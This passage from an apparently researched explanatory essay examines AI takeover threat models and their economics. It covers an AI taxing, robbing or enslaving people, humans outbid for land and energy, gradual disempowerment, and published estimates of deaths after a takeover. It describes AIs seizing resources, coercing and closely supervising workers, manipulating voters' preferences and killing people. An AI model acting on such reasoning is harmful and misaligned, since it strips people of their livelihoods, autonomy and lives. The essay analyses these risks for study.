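Thompson then supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. The local AI can steal everything, or it can *skim*, taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival's territory and never bring it back, so a patient AI would rather skim than lose that income. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them.

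Being able to flee to a rival AI protects people only if some rival would take less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent, but if every AI took everything newcomers had, people would gain nothing by fleeing. They also can't take mines and farmland with them, and an AI that no government can stop could presumably close its borders. If the AIs were racing one another to build industry, the whole planet might become unlivable.

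### The AI as a tax collector

If people cannot escape, perhaps because the AIs collude or because one is far stronger than the rest, Thompson expects the AI in control to tax them. The argument follows the economist Mancur Olson, who compared bandits who rob a village and move on with a bandit who stays and rules it. The bandit who stays does better by taking only part of each harvest, because he also lives off the next one.

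Let S be what the AI gains this year by taking everything, T the yearly tax it could collect indefinitely, and s the smaller amount it could take each year after a seizure, when people have little reason to produce. With a discount factor of δ, taxing people for ever is worth T / (1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is the extra amount the AI gets this year by taking everything. The left side is the discounted loss from getting s instead of S afterwards.

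Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. Then 95δ must be at least 70, so the discount factor δ must be at least about 0.74. The table shows how this minimum changes with the amount of tax that people can bear.

| Yearly tax | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes people | Year in which taxing has brought in more overall than seizing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | 3rd |
| 30 | 0.74 | 4th |
| 20 | 0.84 | 7th |
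| 10 | 0.95 | 20th |
| 5 | None | Never |

In the last row, the tax is no more than the AI would collect from people it had already stripped, so taxing isn't worthwhile however patient the AI is.

Thompson thinks a powerful AI would easily be patient enough, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies ahead. But the AI's patience also depends on how fast it could grow in the meantime. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate that an economy's physical output would double roughly every year if machines did all the work.

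If the AI could put seized metal, machines or land to work at once, their value to it would double within a year, so the same resources arriving a year later would be worth half as much. Even an AI that cared equally about every future year would therefore act as if its discount factor were 0.5 while the growth lasted, and in the example it would take everything.

Thompson also warns that one proposed safety measure could backfire. Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, because these would have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. If such an AI took power anyway, it would be the kind most likely to take everything people have. This drawback has to be weighed against the lower chance that such an AI takes power.

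A patient AI might limit its own power to get people to invest more, as rulers have sometimes done with their subjects. It could fix the tax rate in advance or promise to take no more than a certain share. People couldn't enforce such a promise, but an AI that wanted them to keep investing would have a reason to keep it.

### Payment in advance

In the bleakest version, the AI gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. It doesn't care about next year's output, so it takes all the zinc it finds. People expect this and produce only enough for themselves.

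Thompson points out that the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made yet. But it can pay for the zinc in advance, and people then produce it and hand it over. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

Suppose the AI gains E from this trade and I from ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance only if its discount factor over the wait for the zinc is at least I / E. If E is 10 and I is 8, the factor has to be at least 0.8. A less patient AI leaves people alone at subsistence.

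This argument is weaker than the one about taxes. People can withhold their work only if the AI can't force them to do it, and an AI this strong could threaten to kill them unless they made zinc. Thompson also assumes that people would keep their promise to make the zinc because the AI would otherwise take the little they had. But the payoffs leave out the work that people would avoid by not making it. If avoiding that work mattered more to them than what the AI could take, they would break the promise, and an AI that expected this would not pay them.

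### When people end up at subsistence

The table gives the possible outcomes at each stage.

| People's position | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | The AI buys what it wants, if punishing a theft costs people less than the theft does | The AI steals, and nobody punishes it |
| They can flee to a rival AI | The AI skims, if it is patient enough | The AI takes everything once, and people flee to a rival that skims |
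| They can't escape | The AI taxes them, if it is patient enough | The AI takes everything they make, year after year |
| The AI has one chance to take from them | The AI pays in advance, if it is patient enough | The AI ignores them, and they produce only for subsistence |

If an impatient AI ignores people, they live at subsistence. If it keeps taking everything and they can't escape, they live at subsistence or below. People who pay taxes to the AI could live well or badly, because Thompson requires only that the tax leave them a reason to keep producing. For example, if each percentage point of tax reduced output by 1% of its untaxed level, a 50% tax would bring in the most revenue. Output would halve and people would keep half of what remained, leaving them with a quarter of what they had before.

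A patient AI that pays in advance leaves people with the full gains from trade, just as they had when they could punish theft. This surprisingly good result for people who have no power comes from assuming that the AI can't force them to work. It also means the payoffs don't quite match Thompson's description of people's welfare as getting worse at each stage.

### Slavery

Thompson treats enslavement as a variant of taxation, in which the AI owns what people produce and doesn't pay them the market price for it. A patient owner would still provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output over the long run, and would avoid torture that lowered output. Thompson concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty".

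An AI might still be cruel to people if it gained from doing so. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the example of chickens. Factory farms keep hens in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get eggs, and breeders have produced chickens whose breasts grow so large that they can't walk. An AI that kept people only for what they produce might likewise confine them in bad conditions to save resources, decide who has children, and replace them with cloned or engineered people who produce more.

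The comparison isn't perfect, because a hen lays eggs whether or not she wants to, but people can work badly on purpose. Human rulers often leave their subjects something to work for because they can't watch everyone, but an AI might be able to. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them exactly what to do. An AI with that much supervision could punish slacking directly and would have little reason to leave people more than their upkeep. Skilled thinking is harder to supervise, but AIs would probably need people less for that than for physical work.

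### Hot dogs and horses

Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if the AI is impatient and they can neither punish it nor leave. This assumes that the AI wants what people make. Thompson defends the assumption with the principle of comparative advantage, much as Salib and Goldstein do. The AI would gain by leaving zinc production to people and using its computing power for something harder, such as designing spacecraft.

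Yudkowsky explains the principle with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is better at making both.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is only slightly better than Sylvania at making hot dogs but much better at making buns. So Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both get what they wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

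Yudkowsky objects that this arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate. According to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another page on the book's website, the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. An 80% fall in today's population of 8 billion would leave 1.6 billion people.

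The forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* partly corrects the comparison with horses. Comparative advantage describes parties who own themselves and can refuse to trade and go back to supporting themselves. Horses never had that choice, so the principle doesn't apply to them, and their fate doesn't show that it fails. It also wouldn't apply to people under an AI that could take their land, their labour or both. If people could produce more with some sunlight than the AI could, the AI might force them to work rather than pay them.

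*What about the horses*, a 2025 reply to the comparison of human workers to horses, defends the claim that human work would not become worthless. Some of the critics it answers accept this but argue that the work might be worth less than the cost of staying alive. In that case, an AI that cares only about its own gain would have no reason to keep people alive for their work.

### What the same land and energy could do

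Trade can benefit both sides even when the stronger one would gain more by taking the other's resources. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. If the AI instead took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. The AI would gain 1,000 times as much energy by taking it as it saves by trading.

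A self-interested AI therefore has a reason to keep people alive only if they yield more for it than the same land, energy and materials would yield without them. Thompson's model assumes this by making T, the tax, larger than s, the AI's yearly takings after a seizure. That is reasonable if only people can produce the zinc. But suppose the AI could mine the zinc with its own machines and get 40 a year from the land. Then s is 40 and T is 30, and no discount factor is high enough to make taxing worthwhile. A more patient AI would have even more reason to seize the land, because it puts more weight on the extra 10 it would get every year.

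An AI that doesn't need anything from people would have little reason to rob them, as Thompson acknowledges, but it might still harm them as a side effect. Thompson suggests people could then pay it to do less damage, and would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But this would only work if they had something to offer that the AI couldn't take from them or produce with fewer resources.

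Rough figures suggest that the AI would gain from keeping people as workers only for a while. Solar panels could turn the 10 kilowatts of sunlight that grow one person's food into about 2 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run one or two advanced AI chips continuously. The AI would do better without the person once those chips, and the machines they controlled, could do more than one human worker. It might not replace people at first if it were short of chips rather than land, or if it could put solar panels on empty deserts before it needed farmland.

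Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why AIs would take on every kind of essential work, even though the principle of comparative advantage might suggest leaving some kinds entirely to people. If only people did an essential task, such as producing energy, the amount they could do would stay fixed while everything done by computers kept growing. The economy could then keep growing only if computers took on that task too. Once computers can do all the essential work, a person's work is worth at most the computing power needed to replace it.

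That value never falls to zero, but it becomes tiny compared with everything else. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴ in total. Eight billion brains would then do less than one part in 10²⁶ of all computing. Christiano guesses that sparing people would use at least a trillionth of an AI's resources, so in the long run their work would return less than a hundred-trillionth of the resources used to keep them.

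A much weaker party's work can still be worth having. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, which is probably cheaper than paying a person to do it. One obstacle is that nobody can tell the ants what to do, whereas an AI could talk to people. But ants would do the job for about 50 grams of bread a day, and people need far more land and energy, so their work has to be worth far more.

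### How long the AI would need people, and how many

At first, human workers could be extremely valuable to an AI. *The industrial explosion* estimates that people working under the direction of AIs could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots replaced them. By Restrepo's estimate, the world's computers also perform only about 10²¹ operations a second, at least 80,000 times fewer than 8 billion human brains. If computing power doubled every year, it would take roughly 16 to 23 years to catch up. But an AI might need less computing power than a brain to do a person's job, so it could replace people sooner.

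Replacing workers with robots would also pay off quickly. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces someone who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. At first, robots and the machines that make them would be scarce. Binder expects production to go from almost none to tens of millions of robots within a few years.

If machines could do 19 out of every 20 tasks, people could move into the remaining one, and Binder calculates that production could then grow 20-fold before workers ran short. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years. The AI would need more and more people during that time, so it would have a reason to keep a large population alive even while most had nothing to do. Binder thinks machines would probably learn to do the last tasks within that time.

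Cotra thinks AIs would have to become *self-sufficient* before they could kill everyone without dying out themselves. She means that if every person suddenly died, the AIs could run their own power stations, mines and chip factories and keep making more copies of themselves. She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Her estimate relies on rapid progress in both AI and robots, and she thinks very capable AIs might develop tiny self-copying machines that work more like living cells.

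Lee is much more sceptical. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He points to small delivery robots that seemed ready six years ago and still aren't everywhere, and to how hard it is to make robots that are cheap, durable and easy to repair. He also thinks it could take decades to restart the chip industry from textbooks if everyone who worked in it disappeared, because much of what they know isn't written down.

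Cotra answers that companies have a strong reason to train AIs on that knowledge, and that cleverer AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. Neither Cotra nor Lee has a detailed model of how many tasks still need people, and Cotra would like someone to make one. Lee's examples show that robots can take a long time to spread through an economy in which companies have to make a profit. An AI that had taken over could accept losses that a company wouldn't, but it would still have to build and repair the robots.

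To live off human production, the AI would need only a small part of humanity. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people, or about 1% of the population at most. She thinks millions of robots could plausibly reduce this to thousands of people. Lee doubts it, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. For example, if the AI needed metal from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do whatever the robots couldn't.

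If these estimates are roughly right, the AI's self-interest could keep tens of millions of people alive for a few years to several decades. Many of them might have little more than subsistence, especially if the AI could supervise them closely. Self-interest gives everyone else much weaker protection. Binder notes that rulers who get their money from oil rather than taxes can already ignore their people, and often do. But those rulers have to live on the same planet as their subjects, and few want to use all of their country's land for oil production. Neither limit may apply to an AI.

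A patient AI would also have no reason to be generous once people stopped being useful. Suppose that it values every year equally and knows people will be worth taxing for only ten more years. With the same payoffs as before, it would get 145 over the ten years by taking everything now, and 370 by taxing people for nine years and taking everything in the tenth. It would therefore let people work and keep part of what they made for nine years, and then take everything.

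## People outbid for land and energy

AIs that never steal from people or threaten them could still leave people unable to afford food. Suppose AIs can own property, earn money and pay for more copies of themselves. As their numbers grow, they bid up the price of land and energy until most people can't afford what they need to live. This wouldn't be a takeover by Redwood Research's definition, but people could still die out.

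Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, modelled this situation in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). The title refers to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that populations tend to grow until food runs short.

### People and machines as rival populations

Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as tools. Korinek treats both as populations that use up resources, supply work, and grow when their members get more than they need to maintain themselves. The first equation describes production:

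Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α)

Y is everything the economy produces in a year, and T is the fixed supply of land and energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work each person and each machine does. The equation adds their work together, so machines can replace people in any job. In a competitive market, the owners of land and energy receive a share α of all income, and workers of both kinds receive the rest.

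The market-clearing equation requires people and machines together to use exactly what the economy produces:

x_h L_h + x_m L_m = Y

Here x_h is what each person gets and x_m is what each machine gets. The third equation describes growth:

L_h next year = G_h(x_h) × L_h

G_h is the population's growth factor, and it rises with the amount each person gets. A value of 1.02 means the population grows by 2%. Subsistence is the amount per person at which G_h is exactly 1. An equation of the same form applies to machines.

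In an invented example, there are 100 people, a million units of land and energy, and an α of one half. Each machine does as much work as one person. A person needs 20 units of goods a year to survive, and a machine needs 5 for power and replacement parts. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is half of total output divided by the number of workers.

| Machines | Total output | Yearly wage | Price of land and energy (1 at the start) |
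|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50 | 1 |
| 300 | 20,000 | 25 | 2 |
| 525 | 25,000 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 2,400 | 50,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 9,900 | 100,000 | 5 | 10 |

The first machines earn ten times their upkeep, so they can pay for many more. When there are 525 machines, a person's wage only just covers food. Machines still earn four times their upkeep at that point, so they keep multiplying until there are 9,900. People who live on wages alone then earn a quarter of what they need, although the economy produces ten times as much as before. Korinek argues that the economy does not need people as customers, because machines can produce goods for other machines.

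The example treats food and everything else as a single good. But food takes a lot of land and energy to produce, so it would probably become more expensive as land and energy prices rose. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says there are many reasons to expect wages to fall faster than energy prices.

### Owning land, or taxing it

The people in the example run out of food only if they have no income besides wages. Half of all output goes to the owners of land and energy, which comes to 50,000 a year in the last row. The next table shows what people would have at that stage if they owned various shares of the land and energy, divided equally among them.

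| People's share of land and energy | Yearly income of each of the 100 people | Number of people it could keep at subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 33 |
| 3% | 20 | 100 |
| 10% | 55 | 333 |
| 100% | 505 | 3,333 |

If people own everything, they are better off with the machines than without them. The land could support only 2,500 people if they did all the work themselves. The machines could even be legally free, since they would earn only their upkeep, which Korinek describes as being "emancipated but broke".

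Korinek concludes that if machines keep improving, human wages and human numbers will fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- people keep all the gains, and AIs have no property rights
- AIs have no use for the scarce resources that go into what people consume
- AIs can't do without something that only human workers can produce

The first condition is stricter than the example requires, since 3% of the land and energy would be enough to feed everyone. But people would have to keep that share forever.

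Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain that people might sell their land because AIs may be more patient and may earn more from it. For example, a field that brings in 50 a year forever is worth 1,000 to someone who discounts the future by 5% a year and 5,000 to an AI that discounts it by 1%. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, but once the seller has spent the money, their family has no land.

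Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that it may be necessary to limit people's right to sell land to AIs, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Energy, unlike land, gets used up, so people would need permanent rights to a regular supply. A government could instead pay everyone an income and raise it as land and energy became more expensive. Without those increases, an income that covered food at first would eventually buy too little.

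A tax could provide the money. Korinek and Stiglitz show that when one more machine starts work, the other workers lose exactly as much as the owners of land and other scarce resources gain, so the owners' gains are large enough to compensate the workers. Output also rises by the amount the machine earns. Taxing land does little harm to the economy because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. In the example, a 3% tax on income from land and energy, shared equally among the 100 people, would bring each of them up to subsistence, and a 9% tax would restore their original wage of 50.

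*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) lists arguments for and against such taxes. Owners can't move land abroad, and governments can measure electricity use with existing meters. But natural resources now earn less than 5% of all income, and the value of land is hard to separate from that of the buildings on it. Growiec and colleagues expect computers and robots to become the scarce resource and to earn nearly all income. They favour either giving everyone a share of that capital that can't be sold or accumulated, or taxing the capital to pay everyone a basic income.

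Owning the machines helps only if the owners can control them. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes in which people can't fully see what their machines do. Machines that use resources to promote themselves spread until people's consumption falls to catastrophic levels. The post suggests that rising costs might slow such machines and people might have better ways to control them than the model allows.

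### How far wages would fall

In the example, land and energy earn half of all income, roughly ten times their present share or more, which makes wages fall quickly. The workforce has to grow only 6.25-fold to push the wage from 50 to 20. If land and energy earned only 5%, and buildings and equipment grew as fast as the workforce, it would have to grow about 90 million-fold. That is about 26 doublings, or 26 years if the number of AIs doubled every year. Better technology could raise wages in the meantime. But the 5% share may not last. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that land's share of income would rise if other resources couldn't easily replace it.

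*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates how automation would affect wages before land runs short. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year, in line with output |
| AI can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
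| AI can do everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| AI takes over many tasks quickly, but others stay hard for a long time | Collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year |

Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. While some tasks still need people, adding machines makes workers scarcer relative to machines and raises their pay. If automation outpaces investment, too many people compete for the remaining tasks and wages fall.

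When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income, wages in the first scenario peak after about ten years, and human work is no longer scarce after 25 years. Wages then settle at what a comparable machine earns, which could be more or less than the cost of food. In another version, AI also automates research, and wages rise explosively. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they don't model them together.

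Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that diminishing returns will eventually outweigh technological progress. If the numbers of workers and machines keep growing while land doesn't, each worker eventually adds less to output. Technology can make up for this only while it keeps improving, which it is unlikely to do forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

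Barnett also explains why wages would not recover by themselves. Before the Industrial Revolution, workers starved when wages fell below subsistence, and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages back up. But AIs that need less energy than people do would remain after people starved, so wages could stay too low for anyone to live on. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out. Barnett guesses, without deriving the figures from the model, that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

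Other economists doubt that wages have to collapse. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that income from work can survive even as the share of tasks that need people shrinks to zero, if technology makes people productive enough, or investment is large enough, to outweigh the loss of tasks. Laws might also protect some jobs, and customers might prefer to deal with people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples of "nostalgic jobs", which society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. Such jobs could keep wages high if there were enough of them.

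Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that wages may collapse but expect most people to become much richer. They point out that people also live on investments, rent and pensions, and that rich democracies now spend 15% to 35% of their output on social programmes. They calculate that if the US economy and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive generous benefits. Barnett and his colleagues run a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their arithmetic is sound, though, and the disagreement is mostly about whether people would keep control of the money.

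### Why property and votes might stop protecting people

Qatar's citizens live well on other people's work because they control the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose that kind of control.

People now keep governments and companies working for them by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have indirect influence, because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. A government that impoverishes its people loses revenue, and a company that mistreats its workers may lose them. If AIs can do all this work, people lose their indirect influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would also weaken people's direct influence, since a government that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to respect how they vote.

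Each loss can cause others. Companies run by AI might spend their profits lobbying for laws that favour them. Competing governments might support those companies because they generate the most revenue. AIs might also write most of what people read, and so influence what voters want.

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit writes that owning something often means that a state or company has a record of it in a database. The record protects the owner only if the state is able and willing to enforce it, so a model that takes property rights for granted assumes that people are safe from expropriation. Kulveit also compares people dealing with much more capable AIs to five-year-olds dealing with adults, who can easily change what the children want. If AIs could change what people want in the same way, people might sell their land willingly.

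Growiec and colleagues describe a human economy alongside one run by AIs. If AIs respect human property, people may keep what they have while their share of the world economy falls towards zero. But the two economies may conflict over land, energy and minerals, and AIs strong enough to win could set human incomes at any level, perhaps zero. Growiec and colleagues admit that redistribution would then be irrelevant.

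Oil states offer some evidence about how governments treat citizens whose work they don't depend on. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman have little incentive to look after their people, and that governments should therefore tax AI before they stop needing their citizens. It also claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries and Qatar suggest that a government can be generous with money it didn't raise from workers. But their rulers have to worry about revolts, and AIs might remove that constraint.

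People's votes could also lose their value if AIs get to vote. In a story by Critch and Tsimerman, robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons who promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon make and buy most of the world's goods, and people become a minority of voters.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes special corporations for AIs, replies that people will still be able to vote and regulate. They could ban AIs from critical industries, limit the size of AI corporations that haven't earned trust, and pay everyone a basic income. This is a good answer as long as only people vote and governments obey election results. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep obeying them.

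The main criticism of their argument is that people would notice and respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with such problems as they emerge, and guesses that the problems are about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It adds that handing decisions to AIs that share human goals could be good. If AIs faithfully serve their owners, the more likely danger is that a few rich people end up ruling everyone else. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats even that as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

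*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might well cause unrest that slows that progress.

The criticism is strongest early on, when people can still change the law. It is weaker if each step makes the next one harder to reverse. For example, a country that restricts its AIs might fall behind rivals that don't, so its voters could have good reason to hesitate even if they saw the danger. But people don't need to understand the whole process to protect themselves. A tax or a right to land secured early could help even if they later lost influence, as long as somebody still enforced it.

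### Comfort, subsistence or slow decline

People could live comfortably if they had a claim to a fixed share, even a small one, of what land, energy and machines earn, because their income would then grow with the economy. But each person's income would also depend on how many people split the share. In the example, 10% of the land and energy would give 100 people 55 units each, which is more than they earned before machines. If the population grew to 333, the same share would give each person only enough to survive.

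Subsistence is also likely if governments guarantee just enough to live on, or pay a fixed sum that later loses its value. Barnett and colleagues think people who own almost nothing might starve. They consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies, but most people live elsewhere.

If people have neither property nor support, they could die out without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people increasingly choose how many children to have. When homes and schooling are too expensive, many might have only one child or none. If each generation were half the size of the last, a population of 8 billion would fall to one person in 33 generations, or about 1,000 years. After 300 years, the time limit in Redwood Research's definition of extinction, nearly 8 million people would still be alive.

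## Estimates of how many people would die

Besides the 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research include a guess that a takeover would, on average, kill about half of the people alive. He bases both figures on the same inputs.

### How Greenblatt gets to one half

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion, which he expects to kill everyone if the AIs have no motive to spare people. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they have at least a slight motive, either because they care a little or because outsiders would give them something in return. He estimates a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough, for example because the AI is impatient, has rivals or never gets round to acting on it. That leaves a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AIs have a motive and it is enough, which he rounds to 70%.

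He sees a 30% chance that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for people, which would overcome most of those obstacles. This lowers the 20% to 15% and raises the odds of survival to about 72% (0.85 × 0.85). The odds improve further because the AI might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain the 15% chance of extinction, but it equals the chance he gives that the AI has no motive to spare anyone.

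He then considers two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that it kills a large share of people, and some deaths in milder cases |
| AIs that want to kill people or do something as bad to them | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, including the cases where everyone does |

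The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to the 25% that Greenblatt gives. But adding them double-counts cases where more than one cause would have led to extinction, so it is better to multiply the chances of surviving each cause. That gives a 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.775 chance of survival, and so a 22% chance of extinction.

If humanity doesn't die out, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. Since 75% × 35% is about 26%, these deaths add another quarter to the total. He doesn't show how he gets the 35%, but his other figures roughly reproduce it:

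- Industrial expansion contributes 14 percentage points of deaths short of extinction, half of them from cases where a large share of people die. Spread over the 85% of cases where it leaves survivors, this is about 16%.
- The takeover itself kills about 21% of people on average when it leaves survivors, because 5 of the 25 points come from extinction and the other 20 fall in the remaining 95% of cases.
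- Hostile AIs add about 3%, if they kill as large a share as industrial expansion does in its bad cases.

A person's chance of escaping all three is then 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%. Multiplying this by the 77.5% chance that humanity survives gives about 50%.

### Which inputs people dispute

Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic after publishing the notes. In the comments on the forum version, he put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to give up one ten-billionth of its resources at 35%. He put the chance that trade would give it a reason to do so at 75%, provided the AI took such trades seriously and nobody offered it more for something else. If the two were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one was true, which is close to his original 85%. But he accepts that they are correlated, since both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds, so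 the combined chance should be lower.

He also raised to 35% the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of people. He left the chance of extinction at about 25%, adding that the figure depends a good deal on what counts as extinction. In an earlier exchange, he had guessed that a catastrophe such as a huge war or a mass slaughter to keep control would kill around a billion people. The notes imply nearly three billion deaths on average even when humanity survives.

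In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50% rather than 99%. This is not an estimate of the average share of people killed, so it matches Greenblatt's figure only by coincidence. If a takeover killed two billion people half the time and no one otherwise, the average toll would be about one person in eight. If it killed everyone half the time, the average would be one in two. Christiano worries most about rivalry between AIs, which Greenblatt counts as one reason a slight motive to spare people might not be enough.

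A reader who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument put the chance of a slight motive at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader gave 1% to care that the AI picks up in training, 1% to trade with humans who kept control in other worlds, and 5% to 10% to trade with aliens. These add up to 7% to 12%, slightly less than the reader's total. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect any slight care to be distorted, would put the chance lower.

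Levin expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

His headline figure is that 89% of people would die on average, given a takeover. But he starts with three chances that don't assume a takeover:

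- 29% that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions
- 8% that it kills between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% that it kills fewer than 1%

The first two add up to 37%. If half of people die on average in the middle group, expected deaths come to 33 of those 37 percentage points, or 89%. So Levin seems to count as takeovers only the cases in which more than 1% of people die. If AIs also took over without much killing in 10 of the other 63 points, the figure would fall to 33 out of 47, or 70%. Part of the gap between Levin's and Greenblatt's estimates may therefore come from whether they count takeovers in which very few people die.

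The next table changes one of Greenblatt's inputs at a time. Three of the new values are not anyone's stated estimate. The 50% is invented, the 1% represents near-certainty that the AI has no motive, and the 75% is roughly the value needed to match Levin's estimate.

| Source of the disagreement | Input that changes | Greenblatt's value | New value | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
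|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | | | 22% | 50% |
| Greenblatt's later comments | Industrial expansion kills a large share of people | 25% | 35% | 22% | 55% |
| Doubts that slight care is enough | A slight motive fails | 15% | 50% | 22% | 64% |
| Levin | The takeover itself kills everyone | 5% | 75% | 80% | 87% |
| The sceptical reader | The AI has a motive to spare people | 85% | 10–15% | 86–91% | 91–94% |
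| Yudkowsky and Soares | The AI has a motive to spare people | 85% | 1% | 99% | 99% |

The third row assumes that some people survive when an AI's slight motive to spare people fails, as Greenblatt seems to assume in his figures. If the AI ignored its preference, as in the argument about peaches and apples, everyone would die in those cases, and extinction would rise to 61% and average deaths to 73%.

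The estimate depends most on the chance that the AI has a motive to spare people. If the other inputs stay fixed, lowering that chance by 10 percentage points raises the chance of extinction by about 9 points and average deaths by about 6 points.

### Chances that don't assume a takeover

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Outlook India, *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*). He considers the risk from existing models low. He also said that Anthropic has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

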